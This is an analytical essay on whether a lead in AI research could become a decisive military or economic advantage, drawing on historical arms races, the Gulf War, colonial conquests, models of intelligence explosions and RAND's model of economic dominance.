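Historians remember *Dreadnought* and the chlorine attack at Ypres because they were dramatic, and a list of famous cases leaves out most others. Some omissions make leads look shorter than they were. Bostrom's lags cover only achievements that the rival eventually matched, so they exclude the American lead in landing people on the Moon, which the Soviet Union never did. The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted more than thirty years. Secrets could be kept much longer in earlier times, and Bostrom notes that China had a monopoly on silk for over two thousand years. Other omissions make leads look more important than they were, because few people write about new weapons that made no difference.

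Bostrom's six races also overlap. The Soviet R-7 missile and the rockets that launched Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, belonged to the same family, so three of the lags come largely from one contest in rocketry. All six races involve the same two countries, each of which spent enormous sums to keep up with the other.

Poorer countries, or ones that started later, took far longer to catch up. China tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the United States and put a person in space 42 years after the Soviet Union. So the leader in AI might be only months ahead of its main rival and decades ahead of almost everyone else. The longer lead would matter for controlling the world but wouldn't help much against the rival. But late starters can speed up. China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, less than half the time the United States took.

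Catching up also meant different things in different races. Britain matched *Gloire* by building a better ship, but Allied soldiers could reduce the effect of chlorine with masks, and the Soviet Union could deter the United States with far fewer bombs than the United States had. A single average across these races would combine the time a rival needs to copy a weapon with the often much shorter time it needs to make the weapon less useful.

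None of these technologies sped up research in the way that AI might. Owning a dreadnought didn't help British engineers design the next one, so German engineers could work just as fast and close the gap. Bostrom argues that even a lead of ordinary length could be decisive in AI, because the lags in these earlier races were all longer than the days or weeks in which AI might go from human level to superintelligence.

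## Wars decided by a large technological gap

Great powers in an arms race have usually been only a few years apart in technology, so people who expect an AI lead to be decisive point to wars with a much larger technological gap. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Britain's nineteenth-century colonial wars would support the argument equally well.

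### Forces and losses in the Gulf War

The Gulf War began on 17 January 1991 and ended on 28 February. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, and ground troops then freed Kuwait in only four days, according to Jamieson (2015) in *The Victor*. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that Iraq at least matched the Coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, but suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths to the Coalition's 292 and lost more than 3,000 tanks to the Coalition's 31.

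Iraq probably had far fewer soldiers there than that suggests. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates that 360,000 were in and around Kuwait and that about 150,000 of them deserted during the bombing, which would have left roughly 200,000 to face the ground attack. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), gives the Coalition 795,000 troops, which probably includes sailors and aircrew.

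Nobody knows how many Iraqi soldiers died in the Gulf War. Early estimates went as high as 100,000 (Frontline, *iraqi death toll*). A week after the war, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the toll was in the tens of thousands but would probably never be known, and one historian put it at 30,000 to 40,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Number of Iraqis Killed in War May Never Be Known*, 1991). The former intelligence analyst John Heidenrich gave a much lower estimate of 1,500 deaths, and at most 6,500. Only about 2,000 of the 71,000 Iraqi prisoners had wounds, and Heidenrich assumed that three soldiers were wounded for each one killed (Bellamy, *Gulf war body count drops to 1,500 Iraqis*, 1993).

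Conetta estimates 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi military deaths and about 3,500 civilian deaths. This seems more plausible than Heidenrich's 1,500. Conetta cites 590 Iraqi deaths in one battle and Biddle gives 340 for another, which together would be more than 60 percent of Heidenrich's figure.

Biddle counts 240 Coalition deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers and less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The closest published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

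### Biddle's explanation of the Coalition victory

Biddle argues that technology produced the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with Iraqi mistakes and a large difference in skill. Neither bombing nor better tanks can be the whole explanation. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them probably fought back. US Marines fought in M60 tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s usually lose mock battles to a highly skilled opponent simulating an army with T-72s, Iraq's best tank.

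His main case is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American unit of 9 tanks and 12 lightly armoured Bradleys ran into the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. It hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. It and two neighbouring units destroyed an entire brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire.

The Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground, as American crews do. The sand couldn't stop a tank round, and it showed the attackers where to aim. Iraqi observers further forward didn't radio a warning, although one word would have been enough. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and run to their shelters, away from their tanks.

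Analysts later simulated the battle on a computer, changing one or two factors at a time. The Americans' main advantages were thermal sights, which see heat through darkness and dust, and control of the air.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions and no warning (the real battle) | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | No warning | 5 |
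| Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air control only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Air control only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air control, but a straggling formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Almost 50 lost vehicles would have been more than 70 percent of the American force. Good positions help so much because a properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target. Until then, a thermal sight that works through a sandstorm can't detect it, so the fight begins at a range where both sides can see.

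In the simulation, the Iraqis also lost just as badly when only one mistake was corrected, so that they had good positions but no warning, or warning but poor positions. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons make mistakes more damaging, which widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 20- to 30-year technological gap may also be too high. The T-72 entered Soviet service in the early 1970s and the M1A1 entered American service in the mid-1980s. Iraq's best tanks were therefore only about twelve years behind, though many of its other weapons were older.

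### Replies to Biddle

The political scientist Daryl Press replied that the Coalition would have won easily with either its technology or its skill alone. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without losses, which suggested to him that skill was enough. He drew the same conclusion about technology from Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks survived hits at close range.

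In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answered that Burqan was mostly a defensive battle, and defending is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s hit M1A1s no more than 11 times but knocked out four. Better gunners who aimed for the thinner armour on the sides and rear could have destroyed many more.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why Iraq lost so badly, while Biddle asked why the Coalition's losses were lower than any earlier attacker's. Press's question matters more for dominance. If the Iraqis had fought well, the Coalition would have lost far more people, but it could have sent in more units and would probably still have won. A country that could defeat its rival's army at Israel's 1967 loss rate would have a huge advantage, even though that rate was ten times the Coalition's in the Gulf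 War.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied too heavily on one battle and neglected what weeks of bombing had done to the Iraqis' ability to fight. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqi army had been no more competent in its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it faced almost no threat from the air. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also rejects the idea that air power won the war, and gives much of the credit to American and British ground troops, who were better trained and equipped.

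John Mueller thought that most Iraqis didn't want to fight. In *The Perfect Enemy*, he complains that prominent analysts explained the American success with almost no attention to Iraqi morale. The desertions and the large number of conscripts who surrendered near the border support his view. But the Republican Guard fought back, and even counterattacked after dark at 73 Easting.

In his reply to Press, Biddle says he suspects that the Iraqis would have done just as badly with American equipment, but he concedes that "gross inferiority" in technology would surely have been disabling. His work makes the Gulf War poor evidence that technology alone would defeat a skilled army, but it doesn't show that skill could make up for a gap as large as the one Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

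### Steel, smallpox and allies in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which may have had 200,000 inhabitants. The Aztecs had no steel, guns or horses. Their obsidian blades cut flesh well but shattered on steel armour, and a few Spanish horsemen could scatter infantry in open country. Measuring this gap in years makes little sense, because nobody in Mexico was close to inventing steel.

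On the night of 30 June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred Spaniards, even though his force had steel, guns and horses. These were much less useful on a narrow causeway across a lake, with Aztec warriors attacking from canoes on both sides.

Smallpox reached the city that autumn. Another Spanish expedition had brought it to Mexico, where the local people had no immunity. Many Spaniards were immune because they had survived it as children. The disease may have killed a third or more of the people in the region, though estimates vary widely. It killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, but also many of Cortés's allies, so it weakened both sides.

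Those allies supplied most of his army. Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, fought Cortés in 1519 and then joined him. When he came back to besiege Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and at least 50,000 indigenous soldiers, with some estimates as high as 200,000. Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers of 13 small warships over the mountains. The ships' guns gave Cortés control of the lake, which let him cut off the city's food.

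Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without threatening their capital, so Spanish weapons and ships probably made a decisive difference. But 900 Spaniards could hardly have taken the city alone. Cortés also lost a large share of his men, which a modern government would find hard to accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the comparison in a single sentence and don't discuss disease or allies. A country with an AI lead would have no equivalent of smallpox unless it was willing to use biological weapons, and both it and its rival might have allies.

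### British victories in Sudan and China

On 2 September 1898, near Omdurman in Sudan, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 men led by the Khalifa, the country's ruler. Kitchener had modern rifles and artillery, gunboats on the Nile and about 40 Maxim guns, early machine guns that fired around 500 rounds a minute. Most of the Khalifa's men attacked on foot, in daylight, across an open plain, and few got within 300 metres of Kitchener's line. About 11,000 of the Khalifa's men died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

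Twenty-one of those 48 were British lancers, who charged what looked like a few hundred men and found more than 2,000 waiting in a dry watercourse. The 21 died within minutes. Kitchener had worried that the Khalifa would attack at night, when the British gunners could not have seen far. The Khalifa attacked in daylight instead, so the loser, as in Iraq, made choices that suited the winner's weapons.

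Fifteen years earlier, in November 1883, the same Sudanese movement had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a retired British officer, William Hicks. Hicks had artillery and machine guns, but his soldiers were badly trained and had run short of water. The victors captured thousands of rifles but couldn't make good ammunition for them or build newer weapons, so they were much further behind when Kitchener came.

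Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia imported modern rifles and cannon from Europe, some of them from Italy itself. When Italy invaded, about 100,000 Ethiopians met a force of fewer than 18,000 at Adwa in March 1896 and killed around 6,000 of its men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Treating Omdurman as the typical colonial battle leaves out Adwa, where access to foreign weapons and greater numbers were enough for Ethiopia to win.

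The First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 is closer to a war between great powers, because China had the largest economy in the world. Many of China's cannon followed seventeenth-century designs. Britain had steamships that could tow warships upriver, and in July 1842 it blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China signed a treaty the next month, agreeing to give up Hong Kong Island, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Several thousand Chinese soldiers died in the war. About 70 British soldiers and sailors died in battle, and disease killed many more of them. A large technological gap let Britain impose terms on a much bigger country, but Britain did not conquer China or try to govern it.

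### Whether an AI lead could recreate these conditions

Iraq bought most of its advanced weapons abroad, and a United Nations embargo cut off its supplies in August 1990. China now designs its own stealth fighters, missiles and AI models, so it could respond to a new American weapon much better than Iraq could, though only if it had enough time. During the Opium War, Chinese officials saw what steamships could do and built paddle boats, but men had to turn the wheels because nobody could supply engines. If superintelligence compressed decades of progress into a few years, China's modern industry might be almost as far behind as its industry was then.

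A rival would also have had a long time to study these wars. War on the Rocks notes that other powers responded to the Gulf War by looking for American weaknesses to exploit. They may have paid too little attention to the skill of soldiers. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mention the need for better soldiers, but mainly conclude that the army, navy and air force must fight together. If China's troops are less skilled than their equipment would lead observers to expect, an opponent's lead in AI could hurt them more than a comparison of weapons would predict.

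AI could also change how many mistakes each side makes. The Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting were elementary, and even a fairly ordinary AI adviser could tell a commander to dig in his tanks or to treat a silent observation post as a warning. A country a year or two behind in AI might therefore fight much better than Iraq did. But in Biddle's simulation, the Iraqis did much better only when they corrected both mistakes. A superintelligent attacker might also find weaknesses that no human or weaker AI would recognise, such as a flaw in an air-defence radar's software. Every defence would then contain mistakes, and by Biddle's reasoning, technology could be decisive even against a skilled army.

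The Coalition also had more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq made no serious attempt to stop the build-up. China could attack a similar build-up early, so a country with a lead in AI would have to protect its forces as they assembled or strike without a build-up.

None of the winners had to fear for its own cities, because the Khalifa couldn't attack London and Iraq couldn't attack Washington. Iraq did fire about 90 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting the mobile launchers, but investigators could not confirm after the war that they had destroyed any. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers, more than a tenth of the Coalition's deaths by Biddle's count. Its warhead was conventional, but a nuclear one could have killed tens of thousands of people.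 A lead as large as the Coalition's in 1991 would therefore not have been enough to attack a nuclear power safely.

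## Whether a lead in AI would last and widen

Iraq's best tanks were about twelve years behind the Coalition's in 1991. The leading AI developers are usually only months ahead of their rivals, so an AI lead could create a gap that large only if years of progress happened in a few months. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen once AI systems take over AI research.

### How AI research could feed on itself

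Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

If AI systems could find such improvements themselves, each one would help to produce the next. A better training method would make a more capable model, which would be better at finding further training improvements. A company that halved the computing power needed to run its model could also have twice as many copies doing research on the same chips.

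Two things work against this. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress because they duplicate each other's work. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out a common way to combine these effects in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AI systems can do research as well as people can, the growth rate g of their efficiency A is

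g ∝ C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here C is computing power, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, doubling efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 15 percent. If the values were swapped, it would lower the growth rate by about 13 percent, and the explosion would gradually stop. The formula accounts only for adding researchers of the same quality, so Ord thinks it may understate the effect of the systems also becoming more intelligent.

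Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if nobody added researchers or chips. They measure capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to sustain itself. They put the actual gain at around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little help, but it seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the authors call these estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

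*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. A very productive laboratory could advance quickly with a number below one, so fast progress doesn't show that this process has started. The laboratory would be ahead of its rivals, but self-improvement would not keep widening the gap.

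### What would slow an intelligence explosion

Each round of improvement takes time, and Ord uses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why this matters. In the model, automated researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so they complete infinitely many doublings within four years. This result requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero, which probably can't happen in practice. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades.

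Ord expects AI to shorten many of these rounds until each reaches some minimum. Progress would speed up from its human pace to a much faster steady pace, and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. But in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

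If the leader's progress levels off, a rival four months behind should reach the same level about four months later, unless a shortage of chips or something else holds it back. The leader would therefore have limited time to use its advantage.

Automated researchers would also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest into experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might be left waiting for results. Better researchers could choose better experiments, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the shortage. One attempt to estimate this effect from past prices and spending was inconclusive.

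AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power. If AI makes one stage 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half, and further gains at that stage barely reduce it. According to the paper, uneven progress like this is likely to cause growth spurts that stall until AI can help with the slower stage.

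Uneven progress could also keep a lead in AI research from producing an equal lead in weapons. AI systems tend to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and much of mathematics. They might become superhuman at improving algorithms but remain mediocre at work that depends on scarce real-world data. A lead in hacking seems more likely than an equally large lead in submarine design, because a hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked.

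### What the laboratories have measured

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote code by hand in 2021, and by 2025 or 2026 AI agents could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent. Code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026.

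In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending climbed steeply from late July, when Willison guesses employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they do not measure how much faster research is going. If coding takes half of a project and becomes instant, the project finishes only twice as fast. Some of the extra code may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The spending figure measures a cost rather than research progress.

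METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to try to beat the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

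That was a hard place to start, because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Such a robot speeds up the harvest once. AI research would keep accelerating only if each new model could find harder improvements than the one before.

### How many years of progress a lead is worth

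If AI makes research s times as fast, a lead of L calendar years equals s × L years of progress at the normal pace. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade corresponds to s = 10.

| Pace of research | Four-month lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 8 months of progress | 4 years | 6 years |
| Ten times normal | 3 years and 4 months | 20 years | 30 years |

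If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would be worth just over three years of progress, far short of the 20 to 30 years by which Aschenbrenner thinks the Coalition led Iraq. For four months to be worth 20 years, research would have to run at 60 times the normal pace, which would fit a century of progress into 20 months.

The table assumes that weapons research speeds up as much as AI research, although weapons research probably needs more physical tests. It also counts a design as progress before anyone has built the weapon, and assumes that the rival follows the leader's path four months or two years later.

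Most importantly, it assumes that each side speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. Suppose progress then becomes ten times as fast, and the leader reaches that point in January and its rival in May. In those four months the leader makes 40 months of normal progress, while the rival only gets to where the leader was in January. From May both move at the faster rate, so the leader stays 40 months of normal progress ahead, but its lead in calendar time is still four months.

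Suppose AI tools that both sides can use make their progress ten times faster from January, when the rival is four months of normal progress behind. The rival then needs 12 days to get to where the leader was in January, so the leader's calendar lead shrinks from four months to 12 days. Whether a small lead becomes a large one therefore depends heavily on whether the leader can keep its research systems to itself.

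### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once argued, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that a decisive lead didn't require a sudden jump. He was answering people who thought gradual progress would always leave several projects close together. He imagined AI development as a new Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

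In his view, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world at some points during or after the Industrial Revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common. He suggested that nobody took over the world in the nineteenth century because rivals had decades to copy the leader and a whole economy to copy from. An AI company might only have to keep its secrets for a few years.

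Kokotajlo later explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. He concluded that a leader that made only a tenth of its new discoveries itself would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead as a twentieth-century country would have found it to extend a three-year lead to 30 years.

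Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if enough of the research happened in one place. He guessed that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start would probably be enough. One reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which might not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that slower leaks and spying would help the leader, but wasn't sure they would help enough. Paul Christiano, who doubts that a company could get so far ahead, accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

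A government programme fits the argument better than a company does. If the United States or China combined its best laboratories and stopped publishing their work, most of the programme's progress could come from inside it. But the 30-year figure is weak evidence for a claim about nuclear powers, because no country had nuclear weapons for most of the period that Kokotajlo had in mind. A country that could have conquered everyone else then might not be able to now.

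### How far apart rivals have been

Estimates of the gap in AI depend on the models compared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a model of about the same ability or better that anyone could download. Both companies are American, so this 16-month gap was between a closed model and an open one, not between countries.

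OpenAI first previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was free to download, so in this case the Chinese model was also the open one. Two cases can't establish a trend, and release dates can mislead because a company may use a model privately for months before releasing it.

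Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model in six to 18 months. If progress ran at ten times the normal pace, that lead would equal five to 15 years of normal progress. The estimate is for one model's lead over all others, and the gap in a particular skill could be quite different. A country could be a year behind in general ability but much closer in hacking, which may matter more for a sudden attack.

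### What shortens a lead

A rival could catch up most quickly by stealing the leader's best model. The weights are a computer file, so a thief with enough suitable chips could start using the model almost at once.

A thief with fewer chips than the leader would still be at a disadvantage. If the leader had five times as much computing power, it could run five times as many copies of the same model. With λ at 0.5 in Ord's formula, its research would be only about 2.2 times as fast, because each extra copy would add less than the one before. The thief might have to steal repeatedly to keep up, although the stolen model could help it improve its own AI.

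Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which requires only the access that any customer has. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling access to them, and a competitor that sold access to its own models could afford more chips.

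Published research spreads even more easily. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and Google's competitors built their products on it. Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 it had a model that could compete with GPT-4. Researchers would probably move less freely between secret American and Chinese programmes, but some would still pass on information. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies.

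### What lengthens a lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A shortage of chips slows a rival's experiments as well as its final training runs, and limits how many copies of a stolen model it can run. The controls didn't stop DeepSeek, which trained its models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, so they may work better over a few years than over a few decades.

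As long as a leader keeps its methods secret, it has private discoveries to build on as well as everyone else's public ones. Being known as the leader also makes it easier to attract investment and talented staff, and a rich company can lobby for regulations that hold competitors back.

Over several years, the leader could also use its income from AI to buy more chips. If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, a rival wouldn't have time to build a chip industry, but it could steal the leader's AI model. Theft would then probably be the biggest danger to the leader, and a larger stock of chips would probably be its best protection.

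### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND paper *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses an economic model to show how a lead could widen even without an intelligence explosion. He tracks the gaps between two rival economies, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Together with differences in capital, these three gaps determine the gap in income.

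The gaps affect each other. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology and catches up in using it. If the gaps keep widening until the follower cannot restore the balance in time, Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage.

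This can happen in three ways. In an intelligence explosion, the gap in AI quality grows by itself. In a "flywheel", quality and use reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up. When hardware is plentiful and the quality gap doesn't grow by itself, the condition for this is

β × ρ > λx × λz

where β is how strongly wider use improves the AI and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change without this feedback, and are negative if the gaps would close. (They have nothing to do with Ord's λ.) A rate of −0.14, for example, halves a gap in about five years. If both rates are −0.14, the right-hand side is about 0.02. With β and ρ both at 0.13 the gaps close, and with both at 0.15 they widen, but then only by about 1 percent a year. Crossing the threshold would therefore not necessarily bring dominance soon.

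The third way is a hardware "moat". At first, a shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader's higher income lets it add chips faster than its rival, the shortage later protects its lead. This could happen even if the rival could copy the leader's algorithms fairly easily.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. An online article about the results, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that between 40 and 60 percent of the runs reached a hundredfold gap in income that was still growing. The share depended on how long the leader's initial advantage lasted and how fast investment responded. About 96 percent of the runs that reached this gap involved AI improving AI. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached it through use and investment alone, nearly all of them by the hardware route.

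The median time to a hundredfold income gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one. In the model, a follower that noticed the gap could respond by slowing the leader's research and restricting its growth in hardware and use. Without an intelligence explosion, this prevented over 90 percent of hundredfold gaps, even if the follower waited until the gap was fivefold. With one, it prevented only 12 percent. Acting early worked better than acting late, even when the early action was weaker.

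The 40 to 60 percent is the share of tested combinations of assumptions that led to dominance. It can't be read as the probability that one country will dominate, because nobody knows how realistic each combination is. Some of the model's assumptions also favour the leader. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can, works reliably and never escapes control. It also assumes that catching up doesn't get easier as the gap grows, though it might if the follower had more to copy. Sytsma notes that changing this last assumption would probably replace endless divergence with a very large but finite gap. The model leaves out other countries and alliances.

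In the runs where the gaps closed, an early lead brought only temporary gains. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing an AI race would be much less frightening if the losers could catch up in time.

The model measures income, which is a poor guide to whether one country could disarm another. North Korea, for example, is poor but has nuclear weapons. In a typical run, the economic lead also takes far longer to become decisive than the few years in which Aschenbrenner expects the leader to build overwhelming forces. If it took ten years, a nuclear-armed rival would have time to hide more of its missiles and build new ones.

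## Whether a lead in AI could be turned into fielded forces in time

A better AI model strengthens a country's armed forces only after engineers have turned its ideas into tested weapons, factories have made them in large numbers, and troops have learned to fight with them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that open Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. It argues that this gap means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

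CNAS says AGI must be able to do valuable tasks at a reasonable cost before it can be turned into power, and expects that in some cases the conversion won't work at all. It lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Only one of these is directly military, and a loss of control could leave the first country to build AGI worse off.

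### From a design to a trained unit

Design is probably the step that AI could speed up most. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. Testing and production took up almost all of the eleven months in between, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

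Weapons don't need trials on thousands of volunteers, but they do go through a similar series of steps.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inventing and comparing designs, writing software | Collecting data on new materials and on the enemy's systems |
| Testing | Simulations, choosing the most useful tests | Flying, firing and breaking real prototypes |
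| Production | Planning factories, programming robots, tracing faults | Constructing buildings, making machine tools, mining raw materials |
| Training | Simulators, weapons that need less skill | Exercises in which large units practise together |
| Doctrine | Playing thousands of war games | Persuading commanders to change how they fight |
| Use | Planning attacks, choosing targets | Moving forces into position, getting political approval |

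Suppose a new missile normally takes nine years: three to design, two to test, three to produce in useful numbers and one to train crews. If AI cuts design to three months and halves everything else, the missile still takes three years and three months, slightly longer than the longest lead Aschenbrenner has in mind.

Slow production doesn't by itself cancel a lead. If both countries need three years and three months, the leader still gets the missile first, by the full length of its lead. But the delay gives the rival time to notice the programme and work on a countermeasure, which may be much simpler than the missile. A rival with better factories could also start later and finish first.

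In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI finds a brilliant way to use drone swarms in combat. People would still have to make thousands of small decisions to set up factories and production lines, and thousands more to turn the finished drones into something an army could use. These people want different things and withhold some of what they know. For example, a general may not want to lose his tanks, and a manufacturer may hide its real costs. Fearon thinks no amount of intelligence would remove these conflicts.

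How much this slows the leader depends on how many people stay involved. A government could hand most of the work to AI systems that share information freely and have no careers to protect, but it would then have to trust those systems with its arsenal, possibly within months of building them.

### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. He argued that an innovation is hard to adopt if each unit costs a lot, or if a military has to reorganise itself to use it. He called a military's ability to find the money and make the changes its "adoption capacity".

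Britain invented the aircraft carrier but fell behind in using it. It completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft and gave them a low priority. By 1941 Japan and the United States had better naval aircraft than Britain, and Japan sent six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor.

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies could make AI breakthroughs that the US government is slow to adopt, because of its old bureaucracy, its budgeting system and the relationship between the president and Congress. China might get the same technology later but put it to use sooner.

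In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the Pentagon changed course, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026). Better AI would not have prevented the delay, because it came from a change of policy.

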